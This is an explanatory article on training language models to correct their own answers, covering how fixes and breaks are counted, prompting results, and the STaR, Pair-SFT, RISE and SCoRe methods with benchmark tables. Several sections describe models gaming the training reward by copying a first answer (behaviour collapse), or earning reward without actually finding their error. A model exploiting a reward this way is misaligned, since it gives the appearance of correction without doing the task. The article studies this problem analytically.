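# Training language models to correct their own answers with reinforcement learning

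## What intrinsic self-correction is and how it is measured

Intrinsic self-correction is when a large language model revises its own answer without outside information about whether that answer was right. The model solves a problem, reviews its solution, and writes a second one, which may be the same as the first. Interest grew in 2023, when several groups reported that simply prompting a model to review its answer raised accuracy. It fell when later tests showed that much of the gain came from hidden outside help. Since 2024, researchers have tried to train the ability instead of prompting for it, mostly with reinforcement learning.

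The definition of intrinsic self-correction goes back to Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. It excludes feedback from outside the model, such as error messages from failed unit tests, calculator output, search results or another model's critique. Less obviously, it also excludes a loop that stops as soon as the answer matches the key, because each request to continue then means that the last answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of this information on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the answer key was used to decide when to stop. Without the key, it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

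In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) study the intrinsic setting with two attempts per problem. After the first attempt, the model is told that there might be an error and to correct it if there is one. It then makes a second attempt. The instruction is the same for every problem, so it gives no information about the particular answer. In one example, the model must find the remainder when a product is divided by 7. The first attempt reaches 4 · 6 · 8 = 192 but gives the remainder as 1. The second attempt replaces the 8 with 1 before multiplying, gets 24, and gives the correct remainder, 3.

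Methods that train self-correction use an answer key during training, which the definition allows. A checker compares each answer with the known solution and turns the result into a reward. At test time the model has no checker and must judge for itself whether its first attempt needs changing.

Huang and colleagues also raise the objection that a model able to correct its answer should have given the correct one at once. One reply is that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Kumar and colleagues add that strong models can often complete part of a proof when given the rest, yet fail to write the whole proof from scratch, so a draft may let a model use knowledge it could not draw on the first time. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that a model's earlier answer contains no new information about the right one, so revision without outside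 input cannot reduce the model's uncertainty. This seems too strong as a claim of principle, because the statement of a maths problem already determines its answer. After a wrong attempt, a model needs more computation, which a second attempt supplies, though whether a given model gains from it has to be measured. In the same paper, human annotators working under the same two-pass protocol, with no outside feedback, improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average on a multiple-choice maths benchmark.

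### The reinforcement learning involved

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The model is called the policy, written π, and it assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible output y given an input x. On the first attempt the input is the problem, and on the second it also includes the first attempt and the instruction to reconsider. The score is called the reward, r(y), and is usually 1 if the final answer matches the known solution (or the code passes its tests) and 0 if not. Such a reward is verifiable, meaning that a short program can compute it without human judgment.

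A policy gradient method uses samples to estimate which change in the model's parameters would raise the average reward. The simplest one, REINFORCE, samples an output, computes its reward, and shifts the parameters in the direction that raises log π(y | x), by an amount proportional to the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward. Outputs with rewards above the baseline become more likely, and those with rewards below it become less likely. The update doesn't account for how the model reached an answer. A second attempt receives a reward of 1 whether it corrects an error or copies a correct first attempt.

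Most methods add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over outputs y drawn from the policy π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. Training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Kumar and colleagues train with REINFORCE and this kind of penalty.

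Training data are on-policy when the current version of the model produced them. A fixed set of solutions from another model, or from the same model before training, is off-policy, and its mistakes may differ from those the model makes now.

Many of the later methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods often trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same problem and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Each answer's advantage, which determines whether its probability rises or falls, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage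 of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In the form that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out, the objective also clips each update, to limit how far one batch can move the model, and subtracts a KL penalty. When a problem is so easy that all the answers in its group are right, or so hard that all are wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, only the KL term affects the parameters.

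### Counting fixes and breaks

Only two kinds of event change accuracy between the attempts: a wrong answer becomes right, or a right answer becomes wrong. Write the wrong-to-right share and the right-to-wrong share as fractions of all problems, and

second-attempt accuracy = first-attempt accuracy + wrong-to-right share − right-to-wrong share.

The net gain is the second accuracy minus the first. Kumar and colleagues report these figures for Gemini 1.5 Flash, before any training in self-correction, on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The model's first answer was right on 52.6% of the problems. On the second attempt, it corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%. Its accuracy therefore fell to 41.4%, a net gain of −11.2 percentage points.

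Shares of all problems hide how the model behaves when it is right and when it is wrong, because the two groups differ in size. Let p be first-attempt accuracy, c the chance that the model fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. A fraction 1 − p of the problems is open to fixing and a fraction p to breaking, so

net gain = (1 − p)c − pb.

For Gemini 1.5 Flash, c was 23 out of 237, or 9.7%, and b was 79 out of 263, or 30%. The formula also shows why a hint that the answer is wrong helps so much. If revision stops at the first right answer, b is zero and accuracy after t rounds is 1 − (1 − c)^t (1 − p). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this expression and checks it against data. If c stayed at 9.7%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy would rise from 52.6% to about 71.5% in five rounds.

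Without such help, the model gains only if c, the share of its wrong answers that it fixes, exceeds b · p/(1 − p), where b is the share of its right answers that it breaks and p is its initial accuracy. The multiplier p/(1 − p) rises with accuracy, so for the same c, a more accurate model must break a smaller share of its right answers to gain. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the multiplier as 3 at p = 0.75 and 19 at p = 0.95. At p = 0.9 it is 9, so a model that breaks 5% of its right answers must fix more than 45% of its wrong ones, and a model that breaks more than one right answer in nine cannot gain.

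*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports both rates for eleven models, calling 1 − b the confidence level and c the critique score. The table below shows three of its results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, alongside the Gemini figures. The break-even column is calculated from the formula.

| Model and benchmark | First attempt (p) | Right answers broken (b) | Fix rate needed to break even | Fix rate measured (c) | Net gain, points | Source |
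|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 52.6% | 30.0% | 33.3% | 9.7% | −11.2 | Kumar and colleagues |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 71.0% | 8.3% | 20.3% | 44.9% | +7.1 | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 3.2% | 46.8% | 23.9% | −1.5 | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Chat, GSM8K | 95.7% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 7.5% | +0.2 | Yang and colleagues |

Comparing net gains from self-correction is risky when models differ in first-attempt accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its correct answers to incorrect ones than Llama3-8B-Instruct did, but still lost accuracy overall. With the same rates of correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones, Llama would have lost three percentage points if its first-attempt accuracy had been 90%.

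The same net change in accuracy can also result from quite different behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200 on GSM8K. Reitich points out that these totals fit either a model that fixed nothing and broke 8 answers or one that fixed all 9 of its errors and broke 17 other answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports two models with net changes near zero. OLMo-3-7B had the same 533 right answers before and after revision because the procedure kept the first answer by default and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 to 1,216 by fixing 27 answers and breaking 31. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from the accuracies before and after revision alone.

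### What prompting achieves without training

Early attempts to prompt models to correct themselves worked badly when the correct answers weren't used to guide revision. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two, and Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5% over two rounds. They also tried three wordings of the feedback request on GPT-4-Turbo, and none beat the first attempt. Each benchmark had 200 questions, however, so the smallest loss, half a point, amounts to one question. GPT-3.5 kept its answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it did change an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one.

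Huang and colleagues found that some published gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In one text-writing task, the instruction to revise stated requirements that the original instruction had left vague, and revision appeared to raise the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When they put those requirements into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

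Results from 2026 are more mixed. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026) tested five models task by task and found a significant gain on every benchmark when the models were pooled. The gains were largest on Boolean satisfiability, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a formula. Such solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any correct answer to a wrong one, and Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%. On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Haiku corrected its answers on 12.75% of the problems but changed correct answers to wrong ones on 13.25%. Across the collection's 23 sub-tasks, the average gain tended to be higher where answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), ranging from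 −4.3 points on film recommendation to +16.2 on logic-grid puzzles. The correlation is suggestive at best, because two other language models supplied the verifiability ratings.

These gains may be smaller than they appear. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with spending the same computation on extra first attempts. On the open-answer part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, they also asked for a short exact answer in the first prompt but invited reasoning in the later ones. Some of the improvement there (DeepSeek V3.1 went from 35.3% to 47.0%) may therefore come from the model reasoning at length for the first time. Huang and colleagues raised the same concern about weak first prompts.

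Zhang's audit of 29 open-weight models is less encouraging. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest GSM8K gain, from 17.4% to 43.0%, but revision also changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its first-attempt score looks suspiciously low, since Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% for its predecessor on the same benchmark. The second prompt may therefore have partly undone damage from the first. Zhang could check only two of the 82 settings against complete paired records, and the procedure differed between settings, so the counts are better evidence that the effect of revision varies than of exactly how often it lowers accuracy.

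Rewording the prompt does not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B-Instruct a prompt that urged it to look for faults. Averaged over three benchmarks, its fix rate rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but the share of correct answers it kept fell from 90.9% to 67.8%. A prompt that urged confidence had the opposite effect. The wording changed how willing the model was to revise its answers in general, with little sign that it got better at choosing which ones to revise, which is what training would have to improve.

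Language models may already have some ability to correct themselves before they are trained to do so. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' reasoning and let them continue. Open-weight models often recovered, including models without any tuning for long reasoning. A model may spot a planted error more easily than its own, since it was never inclined to write the planted one, so this result is compatible with the poor figures above.

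### Four tests of genuine correction

A trained model can raise its second-attempt accuracy in several ways, but only some of them count as correction. Four tests help tell them apart.

The most basic test of self-correction is whether a model changes more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, with the two shares reported separately. A model that never changes its answers fails this test, however accurate it is. So does a model whose second-attempt accuracy rose in training only because its first attempts improved.

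The gain from self-correction should also exceed the gain from using the same computation to sample new answers. The usual baseline is self-consistency, which draws several independent answers and takes the most common one. Huang and colleagues compared it with a related method in which copies of GPT-3.5 debate each other's answers. On GSM8K, debate with nine responses scored 83.0%, while a vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. Tao and colleagues compared revising with answering again, on the same multiple-choice maths benchmark that their human annotators worked on. None of five models improved significantly by revising, and one got slightly worse. Kumar and colleagues report the opposite outcome for their trained model, so the question remains open for each method. A fair comparison counts the tokens of the reflection itself, which can be longer than the answer.

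A third requirement is that the final answer depends on the reflection. A model's final answer may be determined before it writes the reflection, in which case the reflection has no effect on it. Accuracy figures cannot reveal this. An experimenter has to delete the reflection, cut it short or insert a mistake in it, and then check whether the final answer changes. Replacing the reflection with irrelevant text of the same length is a useful control, since extra tokens might help regardless of their content.

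Finally, the reflection should identify the actual error. A second attempt can be right because the model solved the problem afresh, without identifying what went wrong the first time. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures error detection, location and correction separately, and finds that ability at one does not guarantee ability at the others. A Claude model detected 10% of its errors and GPT-3.5 detected 82%, yet both corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. Tao and colleagues found that models changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so the models had some signal of error, but their accuracy hardly changed. When told which answers were wrong, the models fixed between 16.8% and 41.3% of them. Each question had four options, so guessing among the remaining three would fix 33.3%, and two of the five models fell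 well short of that.

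## Fine-tuning on examples of corrections: STaR, Pair-SFT and RISE

The most direct way to train self-correction is to give the model examples of it. Each example is a fixed text containing a problem, a wrong first attempt and a correct second one. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the tokens of the second attempt from the text before them. These methods differ mainly in where the examples come from.

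### How STaR and Pair-SFT build their examples

STaR was originally a method for teaching models to reason, and did not involve revising answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers. They fine-tuned the original model on the solutions that reached the right answer, then repeated the process using the improved model to generate solutions. When the model failed, they gave it the answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and removed the hint from the training example. They point out that keeping only correct solutions makes STaR an approximate policy gradient method with a reward of 1 or 0, since wrong solutions contribute nothing to the update.

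Kumar and colleagues adapted this method to self-correction. In each of three rounds, they prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash for two attempts at MATH problems, kept only the traces that went from wrong to right, and fine-tuned on those. The second attempt in such a trace is a real revision, because the model wrote it with the first attempt in its input. But successful revisions are scarce, as the untrained model's results showed.

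Pair-SFT needs no successful revisions. It takes a wrong answer and a separately sampled right answer to the same problem and joins them as if the second corrected the first. The idea comes from Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, who trained a separate model, the corrector, and left the model that wrote the first answers unchanged. They drew each pair of a worse answer y and a better answer y′ with probability proportional to

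exp(α · (v(y′) − v(y)) + β · s(y, y′)),

where v scores an answer and s measures how similar the two are. A larger β favours pairs in which a small change made the difference. The corrector's own outputs also joined the pool as training went on. The Pair-SFT of Kumar and colleagues drops the separate corrector and the added outputs, and trains a single model for both attempts in one round.

On GSM8K, with solutions written as short programs, Welleck and colleagues used the original method to raise the accuracy of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 8.57% to 21.26%. When the corrector revised only the wrong drafts, accuracy reached 24.22%. These results imply that the corrector fixed about 17% of the wrong drafts and broke about 35% of the right ones. Breaking those drafts lowered accuracy by only about three points because so few drafts were right to begin with. With the same rates,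 a model that started at Gemini 1.5 Flash's 52.6% would lose about ten points.

### Results on Gemini 1.5 Flash

Kumar and colleagues tested both methods on the same 500 MATH problems they had used to test the untrained model. They also trained a second version of each on data that included right-to-right examples, in which both attempts are correct, to discourage the model from changing correct answers to incorrect ones.

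| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Net gain, points | Wrong-to-right share | Right-to-wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

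Without the right-to-right examples, STaR and Pair-SFT each fixed 27 problems, against 23 for the untrained model, but STaR broke 98 right answers and Pair-SFT broke only 18. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the STaR model had not reliably learned when to change an answer. Both methods' examples all start from a wrong answer, so the lack of examples showing when to leave an answer alone can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps Pair-SFT broke fewer answers because the second half of each of its examples is an ordinary right solution, written without reference to the first half, so that training on it mostly teaches the model to solve the problem well a second time.

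Pair-SFT's gain of 1.8 points is weak evidence of correction. The model changed 27 wrong answers to right ones and 18 right answers to wrong ones. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than one time in five.

After right-to-right examples were added to STaR's data, the model changed only 11 right answers to wrong ones, down from 98, but it also corrected only 13 wrong answers, down from 27. With the same kind of examples added to Pair-SFT's data, the model kept all 275 of its right answers and corrected none of its 225 wrong ones, yet it had the highest second-attempt accuracy in the table.

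*Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for an open model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with the STaR recipe. On the Minerva Math benchmark, the model's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 29.4% between attempts. It corrected a wrong answer on 1.8% of problems and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 1.1%.

However, a model can still learn to correct its answers from data that mixes right and wrong first attempts. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions accompanied by either a right or a wrong first answer, with the right answer as the target. They report that it kept more of its right answers and fixed more of its wrong ones than a model given ordinary fine-tuning. The ordinary fine-tuning used questions and answers but no first attempts, so it was a fairly weak baseline.

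### Second attempts that nearly copy the first

To see how much the models rewrote, Kumar and colleagues measured the edit distance between the two attempts, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. They divided it by the attempts' combined length, so an exact copy scores zero. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution. After training with STaR or Pair-SFT, the models mostly made small edits and often made none, though the Pair-SFT model edited somewhat more than the STaR model. This is behaviour collapse, in which training improves at most the first attempt and the second barely differs from it.

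Edit distance has to be read together with the counts of fixes and breaks, because a small edit can either correct an answer or break it. In the earlier remainder example, replacing an 8 with a 1 was enough to correct the answer. The STaR model trained without right-to-right examples changed the correctness of 125 of its 500 answers, so it was clearly not always copying its final answers, even if it rewrote little of the text.

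Part of the cause is probably how supervised fine-tuning scores predictions. It counts every token of the second attempt, and a revision usually repeats most of the first. A model that copies the first attempt therefore predicts most tokens correctly and does badly only on the few that change. Predicting those requires finding the error, which is much harder than copying. This explanation fits the finding that Pair-SFT produced somewhat more editing, because the two attempts in each of its examples have less text in common.

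Fine-tuning can also make a model retry more often without making its retries more successful. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed Llama-3.1-8B off topic by altering its internal activations while it wrote. They fine-tuned it on examples of recovering from such lapses, computing the training loss only on the recovery, and varied the proportion of these examples in the data from 10% to 90%. With more of these examples, the model retried more often, but the share of retries that improved on the first attempt stayed level. This shows that more frequent retries are poor evidence of better ones, but it doesn't prove that the model had learned only the outward form of correction, because the interference continued during the retry and may have limited the success rate.

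### Stored errors and current errors

Kumar and colleagues found another problem with Pair-SFT. During training, they tested how well the model corrected two sets of first attempts: a fixed set generated by the model before training, and a set generated by the model in its current state. The model got better at correcting the fixed attempts, much better on the training problems and slightly better on new ones, but it got substantially worse at correcting its own current attempts.

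Fine-tuning also changes the model's first attempts. After some updates, the model no longer makes some of the errors in its training examples, and it makes others that the examples don't cover. Because of this mismatch, called distribution shift, the corrections it has learned apply to fewer of its errors.

An experiment on code seems to show the same thing. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro with Pair-SFT and gave it faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2. It repaired 59.8% of them, up from 47.3% before training. On its own programs for HumanEval, a set of coding problems, its accuracy fell from 56.1% on the first attempt to 54.3% on the second, whereas the untrained model had gained three points. Distribution shift explains only part of this contrast, because every program in the repair test was wrong to begin with and the model had no right answers to break. On HumanEval,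 it broke correct programs for 6.1% of the problems and fixed incorrect ones for 4.3%.

On-policy training removes the mismatch by construction, but fresh data change only the input to the second attempt. They don't make copying less attractive, and as first attempts improve, a copy is correct more often. STaR's edits stayed small even though it sampled new traces in each round. They looked similar on training problems and new ones, while Pair-SFT's edits differed between the two. Kumar and colleagues later found that even reinforcement learning on fresh samples can collapse into copying, because a good first answer followed by a copy earns the full reward.

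Learning to predict corrections may not be enough either. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a pilot with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. A teacher that had the solution continued partial answers containing an error until it reached the right result. Fine-tuning on these continuations replaced 25%, 50% or all of the usual training updates. The more continuations a model trained on, the better it predicted corrections to new problems. But when it had to continue from an error on its own, it reached the right answer less often than a model with none of this training. The test used only 25 held-out questions for the smaller model and 20 for the larger, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

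In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), supervised fine-tuning likewise did not make the model better at correcting wrong answers. On a science benchmark, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct stayed at about 29% after fine-tuning, even on its training problems, while the paper's self-distillation method reached about 51%.

### RISE: training over several attempts

*Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents RISE, a method that addresses the mismatch directly. RISE treats repeated attempts as a decision process. The state is the problem together with all the attempts and retry requests so far, and an action is a complete new attempt. The next state adds that attempt and another retry request. Each attempt earns the usual reward of 1 or 0.

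RISE collects data by having the current model work on a problem until it succeeds or runs out of turns. If the model fails, RISE adds a better attempt to the conversation. In the teacher-guided version, GPT-3.5 receives the conversation and writes five answers, and the best one goes into the data. In the self-generated version, the model writes 16 candidates itself. In both versions, the example shows an improvement on an error the model actually made.

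Training then maximises the sum of

log π(ỹ | s) · exp(r/τ)

over the attempts ỹ, where s is the state, r the reward and τ a constant that sets how strongly right attempts outweigh wrong ones. STaR in effect uses weights of 1 and 0, whereas here wrong attempts keep some weight. Qu and colleagues found that this form favoured easy problems, where rewards were already high, so they measured each reward relative to the average for its problem.

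At test time the model makes five attempts. After each one it receives a message that its answer is incorrect and that it should try again, even if the answer was right. Because the message never varies, the setting remains intrinsic, but the message pushes the model harder to change its answer than a warning that there might be an error. The reported result is a majority vote over the five answers. In one example the model gives the correct answer, 25, on every attempt except the third, when it answers 35. The vote gives 25, so the reported result doesn't show that the model temporarily abandoned a correct answer.

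Voting also makes these results hard to compare with a net gain between two attempts, so the table shows them next to the self-consistency baseline, a vote over five independent first attempts by the same model.

| Model and benchmark | Source of better attempts | Single first attempt | Vote over five successive attempts | Vote over five independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | GPT-3.5, two rounds | 37.3% | 55.0% | 51.0% |
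| Llama-2-7B, MATH | GPT-3.5, two rounds | 5.8% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | GPT-3.5, one round | 35.3% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | GPT-3.5, one round | 6.7% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | None (untrained) | 33.7% | 39.0% | 49.4% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | The model itself, one round | 36.8% | 39.5% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | None (untrained) | 45.3% | 52.5% | 69.7% |
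| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | The model itself, one round | 65.6% | 73.8% | 80.7% |

With a teacher, successive attempts beat independent ones in three of the four comparisons and tied in the other, so voting alone can't explain the gains. Some of the improvement may still come from simply imitating GPT-3.5, whose answers appear in the data only as later attempts. Qu and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning Llama-2 on the teacher's answers without the failed attempts before them. That model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 27.4% to 34.0% over five turns, far below the 55.0% that RISE reached. The failed attempts in the training data evidently matter, though the result is weak evidence about what a model can learn without a stronger model's corrections.

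The results with self-generated data are much weaker. Training raised Llama-3-8B's first-attempt accuracy by 20 points, but its gain over five turns rose only from 7.2 points to 8.2. Mistral's gain shrank from 5.3 points to 2.7. (The paper reports the second gain as 6.6 points, but its accuracies of 36.8% and 39.5% give 2.7.) For both models, voting over independent answers worked better than revising. Qu and colleagues attribute this largely to running only one round of training, and expect that more rounds or fully online reinforcement learning would help.

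Recursive Introspection (RISE) also reports results where an external check stops the model as soon as its answer is right, such as 68.4% for Llama-2 on GSM8K, but these don't measure intrinsic self-correction.

Right-to-right examples had mixed effects in RISE. When Qu and colleagues extended each successful trace by repeating the right answer word for word, Llama-2's five-turn accuracy on GSM8K after one round fell from 50.7% to 46.2%. When they added a different right solution instead, accuracy rose slightly, to 51.1%. They suspect the duplicated text taught the model a spurious pattern. The damage from right-to-right data may therefore depend on whether the examples train the model to copy its previous answer.

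In another of their experiments, training a model on its own errors was not always best. Mistral-7B reached 62.7% over five turns when trained on data built from Llama-2's failed attempts, and 59.2% with data built from its own. Llama-2, however, did worse with Mistral's failed attempts (45.2%) than with its own (50.7%). Qu and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's mistakes were more instructive, and that a weak model has trouble learning from a stronger one's mistakes. If so, the usefulness of a correction example depends on more than how closely the stored errors match the model's current ones.

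## SCoRe: two-stage reinforcement learning over two attempts

Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) when fine-tuning on examples of corrections gave little or no gain. SCoRe trains a single model on its own outputs, using rewards from an answer checker and no stronger model. It has two stages because simpler reinforcement learning also ended in behaviour collapse.

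### Why plain two-attempt training ends in copying

Training on fresh samples removes distribution shift, so Kumar and colleagues tried reinforcement learning. They had the current model write both attempts and rewarded only a correct second attempt. Both attempts improved by about the same amount, so the net gain from the first to the second stayed flat. The researchers had expected the second to improve more, because the first received no reward of its own. But the same parameters produce both attempts, so an update that makes the model better at solving problems on the second attempt also makes it better on the first.

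Meanwhile, the share of problems on which the model changed its answer fell quickly. The plot's axis runs from roughly 20% to 40%, so the model still revised some answers. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) saw the same sharp fall in *PAG*, where they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on two attempts.

Kumar and colleagues explain the collapse by pointing out that two strategies can earn the same reward on the training problems. In the notation used earlier, the second attempt's average reward is

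p + (1 − p)c − pb,

where p is first-attempt accuracy, c the chance of fixing a wrong answer and b the chance of breaking a right one. A model can raise this by learning to correct, which means a higher c and a lower b. It can also learn to answer well the first time and then copy, which raises p and sets b and c to zero. A model that goes from 60% to 70% between attempts earns the same second-attempt reward as one that scores 70% and repeats itself. On new problems, the copying model may still give better first answers than before training, but it has learned nothing that helps when a first answer is wrong. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a known problem in meta-learning, where a model should learn each new task from a few examples but may memorise the training tasks and ignore the examples.

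This explanation is probably incomplete. Copying matches correcting only if first attempts become good enough to leave nothing to correct. Training accuracy in this experiment was only around 60%, so many first attempts were still wrong, and correcting them would have received more reward than copying them. A simpler cause may be that the untrained model's revisions did more harm than good. They lowered accuracy on the test problems by 11.2 points, a loss the model could avoid by not revising. Not revising takes no skill at finding errors, so the model is likely to learn this first. It then changes few answers and so makes few successful corrections, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the samples.

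Kumar and colleagues also tried crediting the first attempt with the second attempt's reward, discounted by a factor of 0.8, together with a small progress bonus, but the model collapsed in the same way.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers has a similar effect. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) measures how often models give a new answer when a user keeps asking them to try again. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this rate fell from 78.0% to 65.7% after training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

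### Stage I: improving the second attempt while holding the first still

Stage I removes the easy route by keeping the first attempt from changing. It maximises the average of

r(y₂) − β₂ · KL(π(· | x₁) ‖ π_ref(· | x₁)),

where x₁ is the problem, y₂ the second attempt and π_ref the untrained model. The reward depends only on the second attempt, and this KL penalty only on the first. The usual KL penalty still covers both attempts, but with a much smaller weight of 0.01. Kumar and colleagues set β₂ to 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code, which is 10 and 25 times the usual weight.

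Because Stage I holds the first attempt near its original accuracy, a model that just repeats its first answer can't score above that accuracy. It can improve its reward only by correcting some wrong answers and leaving most right ones alone. This restriction is meant to give Stage II a starting model that still changes its answers, though Kumar and colleagues concede that it looks wasteful, since a better first attempt should lead to a better second one. Their plots show that the rate of changed answers doesn't collapse in either stage.

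However, the objective doesn't require the model to use its first attempt. A second attempt that ignores the first and solves the problem again, more carefully, earns the same reward as one that finds the mistake. Stage I makes the two attempts differ, which is necessary for correction but doesn't show that the model has located an error.

Stage I may also depend on the model already revising its answers to some extent. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) applied Stage I to Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the KL term for the first attempt grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. When this model's second program was wrong, it was a near copy of the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Cho and colleagues suggest that when the two attempts are almost the same text, a penalty on the first also restrains the second.

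To test this, they fine-tuned the model on pairs in which Qwen had written the first program and Gemini the second, so that it learned to produce two different attempts. Training then stayed stable even with β₂ at 0.25. Training the original model without the penalty was also stable. Their hypothesis explains why the penalty and the reward would conflict, but it doesn't fully explain the breakdown. A penalty that only kept both attempts from changing would leave the reward where it started, so some instability in the optimisation must have contributed. Small model size alone doesn't explain the breakdown either, since Kumar and colleagues trained a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and report no such problem.

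### Stage II: training both attempts with a bonus for progress

Stage II starts from the Stage I model and rewards both attempts for being right. It drops the strong penalty on the first attempt and keeps only the weak one on both. Since this could let the model slide back into copying, Kumar and colleagues add a progress bonus to the second attempt's reward, which becomes

r(y₂) + α · (r(y₂) − r(y₁)).

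They set α to 10, so correcting a wrong answer earns 11 instead of 1, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −10 instead of 0. The bonus affects only the tokens of the second attempt. The first attempt earns its own reward of 1 or 0.

In some runs they also gave the model first attempts that the untrained model had written. This widens the range of errors the model practises on, and they found it especially useful when training data were limited.

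*MM-ReCoder* (2026) uses the same training order for a model that writes code to reproduce a chart. The first stage samples one first attempt, generates several second attempts from it, and trains only on the second attempts. The second stage trains on both. Because the model also receives feedback between attempts, the work supports the training order but provides little evidence about intrinsic self-correction.

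### Results on mathematics and code

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, keeping 500 problems for testing. They trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and tested it on HumanEval, which has 164 problems. The counts in the table were calculated from their percentages.

| Benchmark and training | First attempt | Second attempt | Net gain, points | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
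|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 23 of 237 | 79 of 263 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 29 of 200 | 7 of 300 |
| HumanEval, untrained | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 | 13 of 76 | 8 of 88 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 | 25 of 78 | 5 of 86 |

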